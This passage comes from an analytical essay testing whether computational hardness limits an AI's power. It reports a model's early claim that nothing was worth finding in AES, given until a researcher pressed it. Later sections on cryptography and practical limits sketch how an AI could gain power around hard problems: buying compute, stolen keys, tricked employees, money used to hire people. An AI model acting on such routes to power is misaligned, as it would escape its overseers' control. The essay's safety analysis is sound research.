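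Their argument starts by running the algorithm with every box empty. At each opening the weights add up to at most 1, so over T openings the total is at most T, and some box gets no more than T/N of it. They then put the prize in that box. An opening that gives the box weight w changes the computer's state by at most 2√w. For a given total weight, the sum of the square roots is largest when the weights are equal, so the changes add up to at most 2T/√N. Unless T is at least of the order of √N, the final state is almost the same with the prize as without it, and the computer cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

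There are 2ⁿ possible settings of n switches, and finding the right one by blind search takes around 2^(n/2) tests even on a quantum computer. A one-gigawatt data centre can perform about 2⁹⁸ operations in a year, so blind search could handle about 98 switches on ordinary hardware, or 196 on quantum hardware. But the theorem behind the quantum limit assumes that testing settings is the only way to learn about them. A program looking for a setting that satisfies a logical formula can also examine the formula, and might find a shortcut in it.

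### How little anyone has proved about NP

Satisfying a logical formula is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. One way to prove such a problem hard is to show that it needs large circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that nearly all yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions and far fewer small circuits. His counting argument does not identify any particular function that needs that many gates.

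For explicit functions, which somebody can define and compute efficiently, the known lower bounds are tiny by comparison. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang raised the best one to about 3.1n gates for an n-bit input, the highest then known for any problem in NP. For a 1,000-bit input, that means at least about 3,100 gates, while ordinary chips contain billions of transistors. Proving that P and NP differ this way would require showing that some problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than every polynomial.

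Complexity theorists have also proved that several natural approaches to P versus NP cannot work. One barrier, relativisation, applies to arguments like the proof of the hierarchy theorem, which still works if every program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed type of question in a single step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others. An argument that works with every oracle therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

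Many proofs that a function needs large circuits use a property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if a program can efficiently test for the property from a table of the function's values. That test would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which small circuits can compute but which are supposed to look random. Most cryptographers believe that no efficient test can do this. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP needs very large circuits.

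Around 1990, researchers found a way past relativisation. They replaced logical formulas with polynomials, whose variables can take values other than 0 and 1, and proved theorems that fail with some oracles. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique has a similar limitation, which they called algebrisation. Theorems proved this way still hold with oracles that can answer questions about polynomials, but P equals NP with some of these oracles and not with others, so the technique cannot settle P versus NP on its own.

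A proof may still exist, but it would have to avoid all these barriers. Claims to have found one appear regularly, sometimes in journals. An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed that satisfying logical formulas takes at least 2^(δn) steps for any constant δ below 1, which would imply that P and NP differ. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reply that the argument "falls far short of a proof" because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. An argument about AI could easily make the same kind of assumption.

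### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Without proofs, computer scientists work from conjectures about how hard particular problems are. The standard starting point is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each mentioning at most three variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all settings of n variables takes 2ⁿ tries, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. The best methods that people had found before 2026 still took exponential time, but needed only roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables.

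In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem on n variables in O(2^(εn)) time, where the O hides a constant factor. This conjecture is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If ETH is true, then P ≠ NP, but P and NP could differ even if ETH is false.

Researchers have used ETH to derive lower bounds for other problems through reductions, which are quick translations of one problem into another. For example, a standard reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a map-colouring puzzle, in which each point needs one of three colours and no two linked points may match. The number of points is proportional to n + m. A method for solving such puzzles in much less than exponential time would therefore do the same for 3-SAT, provided the formula did not have far more clauses than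 variables. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane removed that condition with sparsification, which splits any such formula into a manageable number of formulas with few clauses. So if ETH holds, the colouring puzzle cannot be solved in much less than exponential time.

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look if ETH were disproved, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which cited an article in WIRED.

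### The claimed refutations

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a paper with the title *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*. It contains an algorithm, found by one of the company's AI models, that solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

time. Hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had found a very similar result. Both algorithms count all the settings that satisfy the formula, which also reveals whether there are any.

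The exponent in this formula, divided by n, tends to zero, so for any ε > 0 the running time eventually drops below 2^(εn), which is enough to refute ETH. But the ratio falls extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods in terms of switches and rules. Counting the settings that obey every rule is easier if the switches fall into separate groups with no rules between them, because one can count each group's good settings and multiply. Two groups of 50 switches need 2 × 2⁵⁰ tries instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard problems do not divide this way, so the algorithm constructs a family of altered problems, one for each value of a number T. At T = 0 the problem is the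 original, and at certain other values it splits into groups, apart from some controlled leakage between them. The result is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute it at the values where the problem splits and then work back to T = 0.

A small example from Dias and Lima has three switches. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The problem does not split into independent parts, because both rules mention switch 2. We then replace switch 2, in the second rule only, with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. Each rule gives each setting a score. At T = 0, the score is 1 if the setting obeys the rule and 0 if it breaks it. When T is not a whole number, the score can be in between. Multiplying each setting's two scores and adding the products over all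 eight settings gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the problem splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2 and equals 3 at T = 1, so it equals 5 at T = 0, which is the correct count.

For large problems the algorithm needs the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. These take a lot of computation because the split is exact only at the chosen value of T. Smaller groups take less computation to count but leak more. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the altered problems so that the total computation stays well below 2ⁿ.

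Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper, but still fast enough to refute ETH. According to Wu and Wang's *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), Anthropic's Lean version covers its theorem about exact counting. Such a check makes a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, for instance that it defines running time in the usual way.

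No human had fully analysed the results when they came out, and GeekWeek reports that OpenAI was criticised for deciding itself which experts would see the proof early. Impagliazzo and Paturi are now helping organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). The review was still under way when Dias and Lima wrote their paper. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, already treat the refutation as established. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, cites their work but calls ETH refuted "if the reported bounds hold". Given two similar results and two computer-checked proofs, ETH is very probably false.

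P versus NP remains open, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithms also yield some new lower bounds, through a method Williams had developed earlier for turning fast algorithms into proofs of hardness. If a certain difficult function had small circuits, a program could guess one, check it with the fast counting algorithm, and finish sooner than a version of the hierarchy theorem allows. So the function has no small circuits. OpenAI's paper uses this argument to derive a bound on the order of m√log m gates for inputs of m bits, at infinitely many input lengths, and Wu and Wang extend the approach to circuits with more powerful gates. These bounds eventually exceed any fixed multiple of m. But they apply to functions that may be far harder than anything in NP, so they do not help to separate P from NP.

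### How much survives under a weaker hypothesis

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. According to SH, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm can decide in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any length, is satisfiable. An algorithm that ran in 2^(L^0.99) time, for example, would disprove SH. The new algorithms are not that fast, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c < 1.

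Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables. They also show how SH affects bounds that researchers had derived by reduction. If a reduction turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a problem of size about sᵇ, then SH rules out algorithms that solve that problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) time, where N is the problem's size and ε is any positive constant. The following table gives some of their examples, with o(n) standing for any quantity that eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n.

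| Problem | Times that ETH would rule out | Times that SH would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Colouring n points with three colours | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Finding a round trip through all n points of a flat network | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

Most of the old bounds therefore weaken only slightly, but the one in the last row of the table, for k × k Clique, weakens more. In this problem, k² people stand in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one person from each row so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. There are kᵏ possible choices. ETH would have ruled out any algorithm that takes about 2ᵏ steps, but SH does not. For k = 64, kᵏ is 2³²⁰ times as large as 2ᵏ.

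Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the stronger bounds by adopting the old bound for k × k Clique as a hypothesis, since the new algorithms are not known to break it. Molter instead assumes that no algorithm can always find k people who all know one another in a crowd of n within a time of at most some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n. This implies several of the old bounds, though in a version that excludes a somewhat narrower range of algorithms.

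Nobody has proved any of these hypotheses either. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails too. One is that the time is at least 2^(L^β) for some positive β, however small. A still weaker one rules out only algorithms whose exponent is a power of log L. They suggest that if P turned out to equal NP, researchers could study the power of n in the polynomial.

### The crossover point

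An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower on every input anyone will ever have, because it becomes faster than its rivals only above a certain input size, called the crossover point. For the new 3-SAT algorithms, every estimate of this point so far is extremely high.

OpenAI's paper does not give the constant hidden in its running time. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 2, the general bound would be lower than the time needed to try all 2ⁿ settings of n variables only when n exceeds about 10³². A constant of 3 raises this threshold to 10¹²⁶, and a constant of 10 raises it to 10³⁵¹⁷. They then traced the actual constants through one of the proofs, which covers formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. For these formulas, the guaranteed time stays above 2ⁿ until the combined number of variables and clauses has a billion binary digits.

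*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proved running time beats those of the best earlier algorithms. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the paper puts the original crossover at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses and lowers it to about 2⁴²⁰ by tightening the construction. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate falls from 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). These figures include only the main term of the running time, so the true crossovers could be higher. The paper is a preprint, and Majdoddin used Anthropic's Claude models to develop the proofs and write the text.

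Physicists often estimate that the observable universe could hold at most about 10¹²² bits of information. A formula with 2⁴²⁰ clauses, or about 2.7 × 10¹²⁶, would take some 27,000 universes to store, even at one bit per clause. Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences of the result. Williams agreed that the result is theoretical, but thought it could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

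The crossover point describes the algorithms that people and AIs have found so far, and does not rule out better ones. Majdoddin's preprint, dated 30 October, four days after the announcements, lowers the exponent in one crossover point from 33,858 to 420. It also gives a lower limit for one family of methods, which includes Anthropic's. Under the same simplified estimate of running time, no algorithm in that family can offer any gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. But OpenAI's algorithm is outside the family, and another such algorithm might have a far lower crossover point. No proof rules out an algorithm that beats all earlier methods on formulas with a thousand variables.

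### What this means for premise 2

The main evidence for a hardness hypothesis is usually that capable people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. AI has recently made this evidence look weaker. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) lists several other standard hypotheses that researchers have refuted with the help of AI. One concerned the time to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and another the time to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

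Chan and colleagues give another example. Given a list of trios drawn from n people, the task is to find four people whose four possible trios are all on the list. Checking every foursome takes about n⁴ steps. The researchers who conjectured that this was essentially the best possible had noted that no faster algorithm was known and added that "this is not for lack of trying". Chan and colleagues used AI to find two different, relatively short proofs that a faster algorithm exists. The better one gives an algorithm that takes O(n^3.957) time. The practical effect is small, since for n = 1,000 this would save about a quarter of the work, ignoring hidden constants. But every lower bound that relied on the conjecture has lost that support.

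Chan and colleagues suggest that human researchers had missed such combinations of known techniques, but that AI may now make them easier to find. This is a serious problem for an argument that an AI will be weak because certain problems are hard. Human researchers' failure to find an algorithm is evidence about what humans can find, whereas Premise 2 needs a claim about what a future AI, perhaps much better at mathematics, can find. The more capable the AI, the weaker this evidence is for Premise 2, and a safety argument most needs to cover the most capable systems.

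Another weakness of conditional results is that, even if every hypothesis is true, they do not determine how large a problem an AI can solve. ETH asserts that some positive ε exists but does not give its value. Suppose an AI has the 2⁹⁸ operations that a gigawatt data centre performs in a year, and ignore constant factors. If 3-SAT takes 2^(0.39n) steps, roughly the speed of the best algorithms before 2026, the AI can solve every formula with up to about 250 variables. If 3-SAT takes 2^(0.001n) steps, the limit is 98,000 variables. Both running times are consistent with ETH. SH leaves the same kind of uncertainty, because an asymptotic statement does not fix the running time at any particular size.

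P ≠ NP is the safest of the well-known hypotheses, but it would give an even weaker bound. It is compatible with an algorithm that solves every problem of size n in n^(log₂ n) steps, which is not polynomial. For n = 1,000 that is about 2⁹⁹ steps, so the same data centre would need only two or three years. A useful bound would need explicit constants and would have to apply at the problem sizes an AI would face. Nobody has come close to proving such a bound for problems in NP.

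The events of October 2026 change how far a safety argument can rely on a conjecture. They do not show that AI can now solve hard problems at will, and no existing computer solves practical 3-SAT problems any faster because of them. But an argument that used ETH to bound AI's optimisation power would have lost its proof in a single day, even if its conclusion were true. Anyone who relies on a conditional result should therefore check whether the conclusion still follows from a weaker hypothesis, as Brunner and colleagues have done for the bounds in their table.

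The hierarchy theorem and the limit on quantum search need no such precaution, because no new algorithm can overturn them. They would support premise 2 if an AI had to play perfect chess on boards of any size, or to search a list with no clues to where the answer was. Neither is obviously required for gaining power in the world.

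## Do hard problems limit what an AI can achieve in practice?

A proof that a problem is hard limits an AI only if the AI has to solve that problem. Premise 3 of a reassuring proof is that an AI must perform hard tasks to gain great power and has no easier substitute for them. Premise 4 is that the mathematical model covers everything the AI can do. Both premises are claims about the world, so theorems about computation alone cannot establish them.

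### The case that complexity will hold AI back

Many tasks that might make an AI powerful are hard in the technical sense. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that a standard form of planning, finding a series of actions that leads from one situation to another, is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved in 2002 that choosing the best amino acids for a protein of a given shape is NP-hard. Francisco Barahona had shown the same in 1982 for finding the lowest-energy state of a simple model of a disordered magnet, a basic task in simulating materials. An AI that plans campaigns or designs medicines will meet problems like these, and better hardware may help it very little if the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

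Walsh adds in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the problems may get harder as AI advances. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the better scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Walsh also points out that an AI could improve for ever without exceeding a fixed limit. For example, if it starts at 1 and gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, it never reaches 2.

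In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applies the argument to the design of AI itself. He starts with chemistry, where exact simulation is still impractical for more than a few electrons, although computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Even the fastest approximate methods need time proportional to N² for a system of size N. Naam then supposes that designing a mind is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could achieve a gain of only 19 per cent, and later gains would keep shrinking. Together they would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

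A simple model reproduces these figures. Suppose that a designer of intelligence I can supply effort proportional to I, and that building a mind of intelligence J takes effort proportional to J². If a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, then an AI of intelligence I can build one of intelligence 2√I. If each AI builds the next, their intelligences are 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4.

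Naam also gives Intel as a real example. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. Yet the time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, questions or rejects every step of the general argument that hard problems limit what an AI can achieve. The argument is that most useful tasks are hard, and nobody can solve large cases of hard tasks. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals and earn only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

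### More computing power

Naam's ceiling depends on every generation having the same resources, but a capable AI could buy or build more computers. In the model above, the ceiling rises in proportion to computing power, so a thousandfold increase raises it from 4 to 4,000. If the effort instead doubles with each extra unit of intelligence, the ceiling again starts at 4, but the same increase raises it only to about 16. Nobody knows which rule, if either, describes the design of minds, or what a unit of intelligence would be.

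Diminishing returns do not prove an upper bound either. Yampolskiy, replying to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gives the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms shrink towards zero although the total grows without limit. The total grows very slowly, though, and takes 12,367 terms to pass 10.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, Naam turns from analogies to measurements and estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research, in which models working without help reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Other evidence suggests that the feedback is already substantial. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess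 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Both estimates concern how fast AI improves, and even if Naam is right, slow improvement could continue to a very high level.

### Typical cases and the travelling salesman

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the inputs that matter in practice may be much easier. Naam listed some important forms of protein folding as exponentially hard. But many natural proteins fold on their own in a second or less, so the cases that interest biologists are unlikely to be the hardest. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used patterns learned from known structures to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

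Planning is another example. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen about a program that translates planning problems into logical formulas and looks for variable values that satisfy them. For one formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time.

In a reply to Gwern, lazygraduatestudent, a Reddit commenter who studies complexity theory, accepted the distinction between worst and typical cases but said that many problems are hard in practice too, and that theory gives reasons to expect this. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.3 clauses per variable are a standard example. Even the best exact methods can fail to solve them at around a thousand variables.

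Researchers have solved a large instance of the travelling salesman problem, even though the problem is NP-hard. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. This instance had 85,900 points, which allow about 10³⁸⁶⁵²¹ possible trips, and the researchers found one and proved that no other is shorter. The points came from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over clusters of machines between February 2005 and April 2006, according to the university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*.

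We can prove that a round trip is the shortest without examining every other trip, by showing that no trip can be shorter. Every point on a round trip has two links, and each link joins two points. So if we add up the lengths of every point's two shortest links and halve the total, no trip can be shorter than the result. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each point's two shortest links have length 1, so the total is 8 and no trip can be shorter than 4. The trip around the edge has length 4, so it must be the shortest.

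For two distant clusters of points, this bound is too low because it allows a separate loop in each cluster. Adding a rule that at least two links must cross the gap raises the bound. Concorde, the program that solved the 85,900-point problem, adds many such rules and divides the problem into cases when they are not enough. It stops when the lower bound meets the length of the best trip found. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2008) later published a certificate that the 85,900-point trip is optimal.

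If every trip is equally likely by default and only one is the shortest, finding that one counts as about 1.28 million bits of optimisation. The computation used roughly 10¹⁹ processor cycles, and the same number of random tries would have yielded only about 63 bits.

None of this contradicts the NP-hardness proof, and the progress took decades. The University of Waterloo's list of records starts with 49 cities in 1954 and reaches 318 in 1980 and 7,397 in 1994. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (2023) still counted three test problems with 100,000 or more points as unsolved.

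### When an approximate answer will do

A delivery company rarely needs the shortest possible route. Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that researchers had shown by 2007 to be at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A superintelligence could shorten it by less than one part in 2,000. This is an upper bound on what more intelligence could achieve, but it exists because people had already found a nearly perfect route.

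Some problems also have proved limits on how well they can be approximated. In Max-3-SAT, the task is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible. If each clause mentions three different variables, only one of the eight settings of those variables makes the clause false, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. Random guessing therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

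A simple method guarantees at least that many. It sets the variables one at a time, choosing whichever value, true or false, would satisfy more clauses on average if the variables not yet set were chosen at random. The better value is at least as good as the average of the two, so the expected total never falls. Once every variable is set, the expected total is the actual total, so the method has satisfied at least 7/8 of the clauses.

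Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing to satisfy any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be true together. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy 88 per cent of the clauses in every such formula, whether a person or an AI designs it. Walsh asserted that heuristics have fundamental limits without naming a theorem, and Håstad's result is a clear example of such a limit.

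The theorem's limit is not reassuring, because it applies to the worst case. On many practical formulas, existing programs satisfy far more than 7/8 of the clauses. The value of the remaining eighth also depends on the application. If each clause is worth a dollar, a perfect solver earns at most about 14 per cent more than the simple method. If the clauses describe a lock that opens only when all of them are true, the simple method may not open it at all.

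Other problems have different limits. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that polynomial-time methods for the travelling salesman problem on a flat map can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest trip. Supporting Premise 3 would therefore require a separate argument for each task about how good an answer the AI needs.

### Easier problems and small advantages

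Complexity theory treats a problem as fixed, but an agent with money or tools can often replace a hard problem with an easier one. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that navigate less well than people. Their owners put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots don't need to navigate like people. An AI that cannot predict what a rival will do might likewise sign a contract that makes the rival's choice irrelevant.

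The problem may also be too small for growth rates to matter. In scheduling 30 factory machines, for example, constant factors such as code quality and hardware speed can decide which agent wins. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast solution to every NP problem.

Small differences in performance can have large effects when agents compete. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading program's 2016 rating of 3358. Under the standard rating formula, the program would score about 94 per cent against him in a single game. If no games are drawn, it would have about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. Both players face the same enormous number of possible positions, and neither plays perfectly.

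Gwern makes the same point about businesses. A shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent may gain a great deal by cutting its costs by 1 or 2 per cent. Biology suggests that intelligence can also have large effects despite diminishing returns. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, by Gwern's figures. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but humans have still changed the planet far more than mice have.

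These examples show that a small advantage can matter a lot, but not that it usually will. A slightly better forecast may be of little use if nobody can act on it, and an AI's advantage shrinks if its rivals use equally good AI. Gwern's objections show that the existence of hard problems does not imply that AI will be weak, but they do not establish how powerful any particular AI would be.

### Cryptography is the best case for hardness

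Cryptographers try to create problems that an intelligent adversary cannot solve, and their designs rule out most of the escapes described above. They choose keys at random, so typical cases have to be hard as well as the worst ones. A nearly correct key usually gives the attacker nonsense, so approximation does not help. Cryptographers can also lengthen the key until constant factors no longer matter.

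AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, has a version with a 128-bit key, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible keys. A one-gigawatt data centre can perform 2⁹⁸ operations a year, so it would need about a billion years to try every key, even at one operation per guess. Computers running on the Sun's whole output could finish in much less than a year. A 256-bit key would make ordinary blind search infeasible even for them, with little extra computation for the user.

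This security depends on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, which would guarantee only that some inputs are hard. Cryptography needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on randomly chosen inputs. Multiplying two large random primes may be an example, since no known method on an ordinary computer can quickly recover the primes from the product. But nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

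Public-key cryptography, in which people publish one key and keep another secret, needs more structure. It relies on a few problems conjectured to be hard, such as factoring and certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that solving random cases of some lattice problems would also solve the worst cases of a related problem. This is useful evidence that the random cases are hard, but the related problem is itself only conjectured to be hard.

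### What Claude found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks developed with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let people check who wrote a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST to find signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

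HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are the same apart from a rotation. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Claude found one, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against larger keys. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but would remove much of HAWK's advantage over its competitors. Greg Wetmore of the security company Entrust reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

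The other attack was on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the message in 7 rounds instead of the usual 10. Anthropic estimates that the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one. The model's first replies were that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to urge it to continue. The attack would need about as much work as 2⁸⁹ encryptions, which might take a gigawatt data centre about a year. The bigger obstacle is that the victim would also have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages chosen by the attacker.

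Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but outsiders can check the HAWK result by running the published code. The cryptographer Matthew Green assessed the results independently in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He considers the HAWK attack significant, and finds it particularly concerning that it combines known tools without fundamentally new mathematics. He considers the AES result a modest improvement that might disappear in practice. Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers made them deliberately messy. He is less confident about public-key cryptography because too few people have studied its underlying problems to rule out better attacks.

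Neither attack affects a system in use, and full AES remains unbroken. But HAWK, like the conjectures AI has helped refute, shows that experts' failure to find a better method can be weak evidence that none exists. Designers can use AI to test new schemes before anyone adopts them, and can choose larger keys than current attacks seem to require.

### Ways around the cipher

Even a perfect cipher protects only against the attacks its mathematical model includes. A typical security proof specifies what the attacker can see, such as encrypted messages, and what the attacker can ask for, such as the encryption of chosen messages. It then shows that an attacker who breaks the cipher within those rules could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof does not cover a programmer's mistake, a stolen key or a tricked employee.

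Attackers have often used such routes. Gwern summarises documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, which describe the agency tampering with equipment in transit, exploiting faulty software and obtaining keys by legal orders or theft. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Before the HAWK result, Anthropic had also used Claude to find flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which came from errors in the code rather than weaknesses in the algorithms.

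So premise 4 can fail even where engineers have designed the whole system around a hard problem. They can make such a failure less likely by checking the code, guarding the hardware and limiting what any one employee can do, but each measure adds assumptions that the theorem about the cipher does not prove.

Premise 3 is even harder to defend outside cryptography. A cipher's designer can ensure that reading a message requires knowing a secret, but nobody has designed the economy or politics so that gaining power always requires solving a hard problem. An AI that could not decrypt a bank's records might still make money by selling software, and use the money to hire people or buy more computers.

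## Is there a theoretical maximum for an agent's performance?

An AI can often avoid a hard problem, but some theorems limit the results an agent can get by any method. Some of these theorems describe an ideal agent that no other agent can outscore. Others limit what an agent can achieve with a given amount of information.

### The ideal agent

In some environments, perfect performance is easy to define but impossible to achieve in practice. Hutter gives the example of chess, where the perfect strategy is to search every line of play to its end, which would take far too long.

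Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, extends this idea to every world that a computer program could generate. AIXI does not know which program is producing its observations and rewards, so it starts by considering all programs, giving a weight of 2⁻ᴷ to a program K bits long. As observations arrive, it shifts weight away from the programs that predicted them badly. It always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the programs according to their current weights.

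The Legg–Hutter score averages an agent's rewards over the same worlds with the same starting weights, so AIXI gets the maximum score by definition.

Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. In the first world, the left button gives half a point per press and the right button gives nothing. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. AIXI presses left first and switches if it gets no reward. It scores 1 point in the first world and 1/2 in the second, so its weighted average is 5/6, the highest any agent can achieve. An agent that always presses right scores twice as much as AIXI in the second world, but its weighted average is only 1/3. AIXI therefore has the best average under the chosen weights but, as Genewein and colleagues point out, is not the best agent in every world.

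AIXI scores less than 1 here because it has to learn which world it is in. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the prediction method that AIXI uses, proved a limit on the prediction error during such learning. The proof is simplest for a world that produces a fixed sequence of 0s and 1s from a program K bits long. The predictor adds up the weights of the programs that output a 0 next and those that output a 1, and predicts the bit with the larger total. When it is wrong, it discards every program that was also wrong, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true program keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The total can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence.

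Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, gives the corresponding bound for sequences with a random element. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of a 1. The expected sum of the squared errors is at most about (K ln 2)/2, or 0.35K. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 347, however long the sequence runs.

These guarantees apply to one predictor, but no other predictor could do much better in general. Some worlds produce K arbitrary binary digits followed by endless zeros. Each can be described by a program only slightly longer than K bits, yet any predictor will get half of the K digits wrong on average across these worlds. The length of the shortest program therefore measures roughly how much an agent may have to learn from experience, however fast it thinks. That amount is often small. If a million-bit program described an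 environment completely, an ideal predictor would make at most a million mistakes about it, and a video call can carry a million bits in a second.

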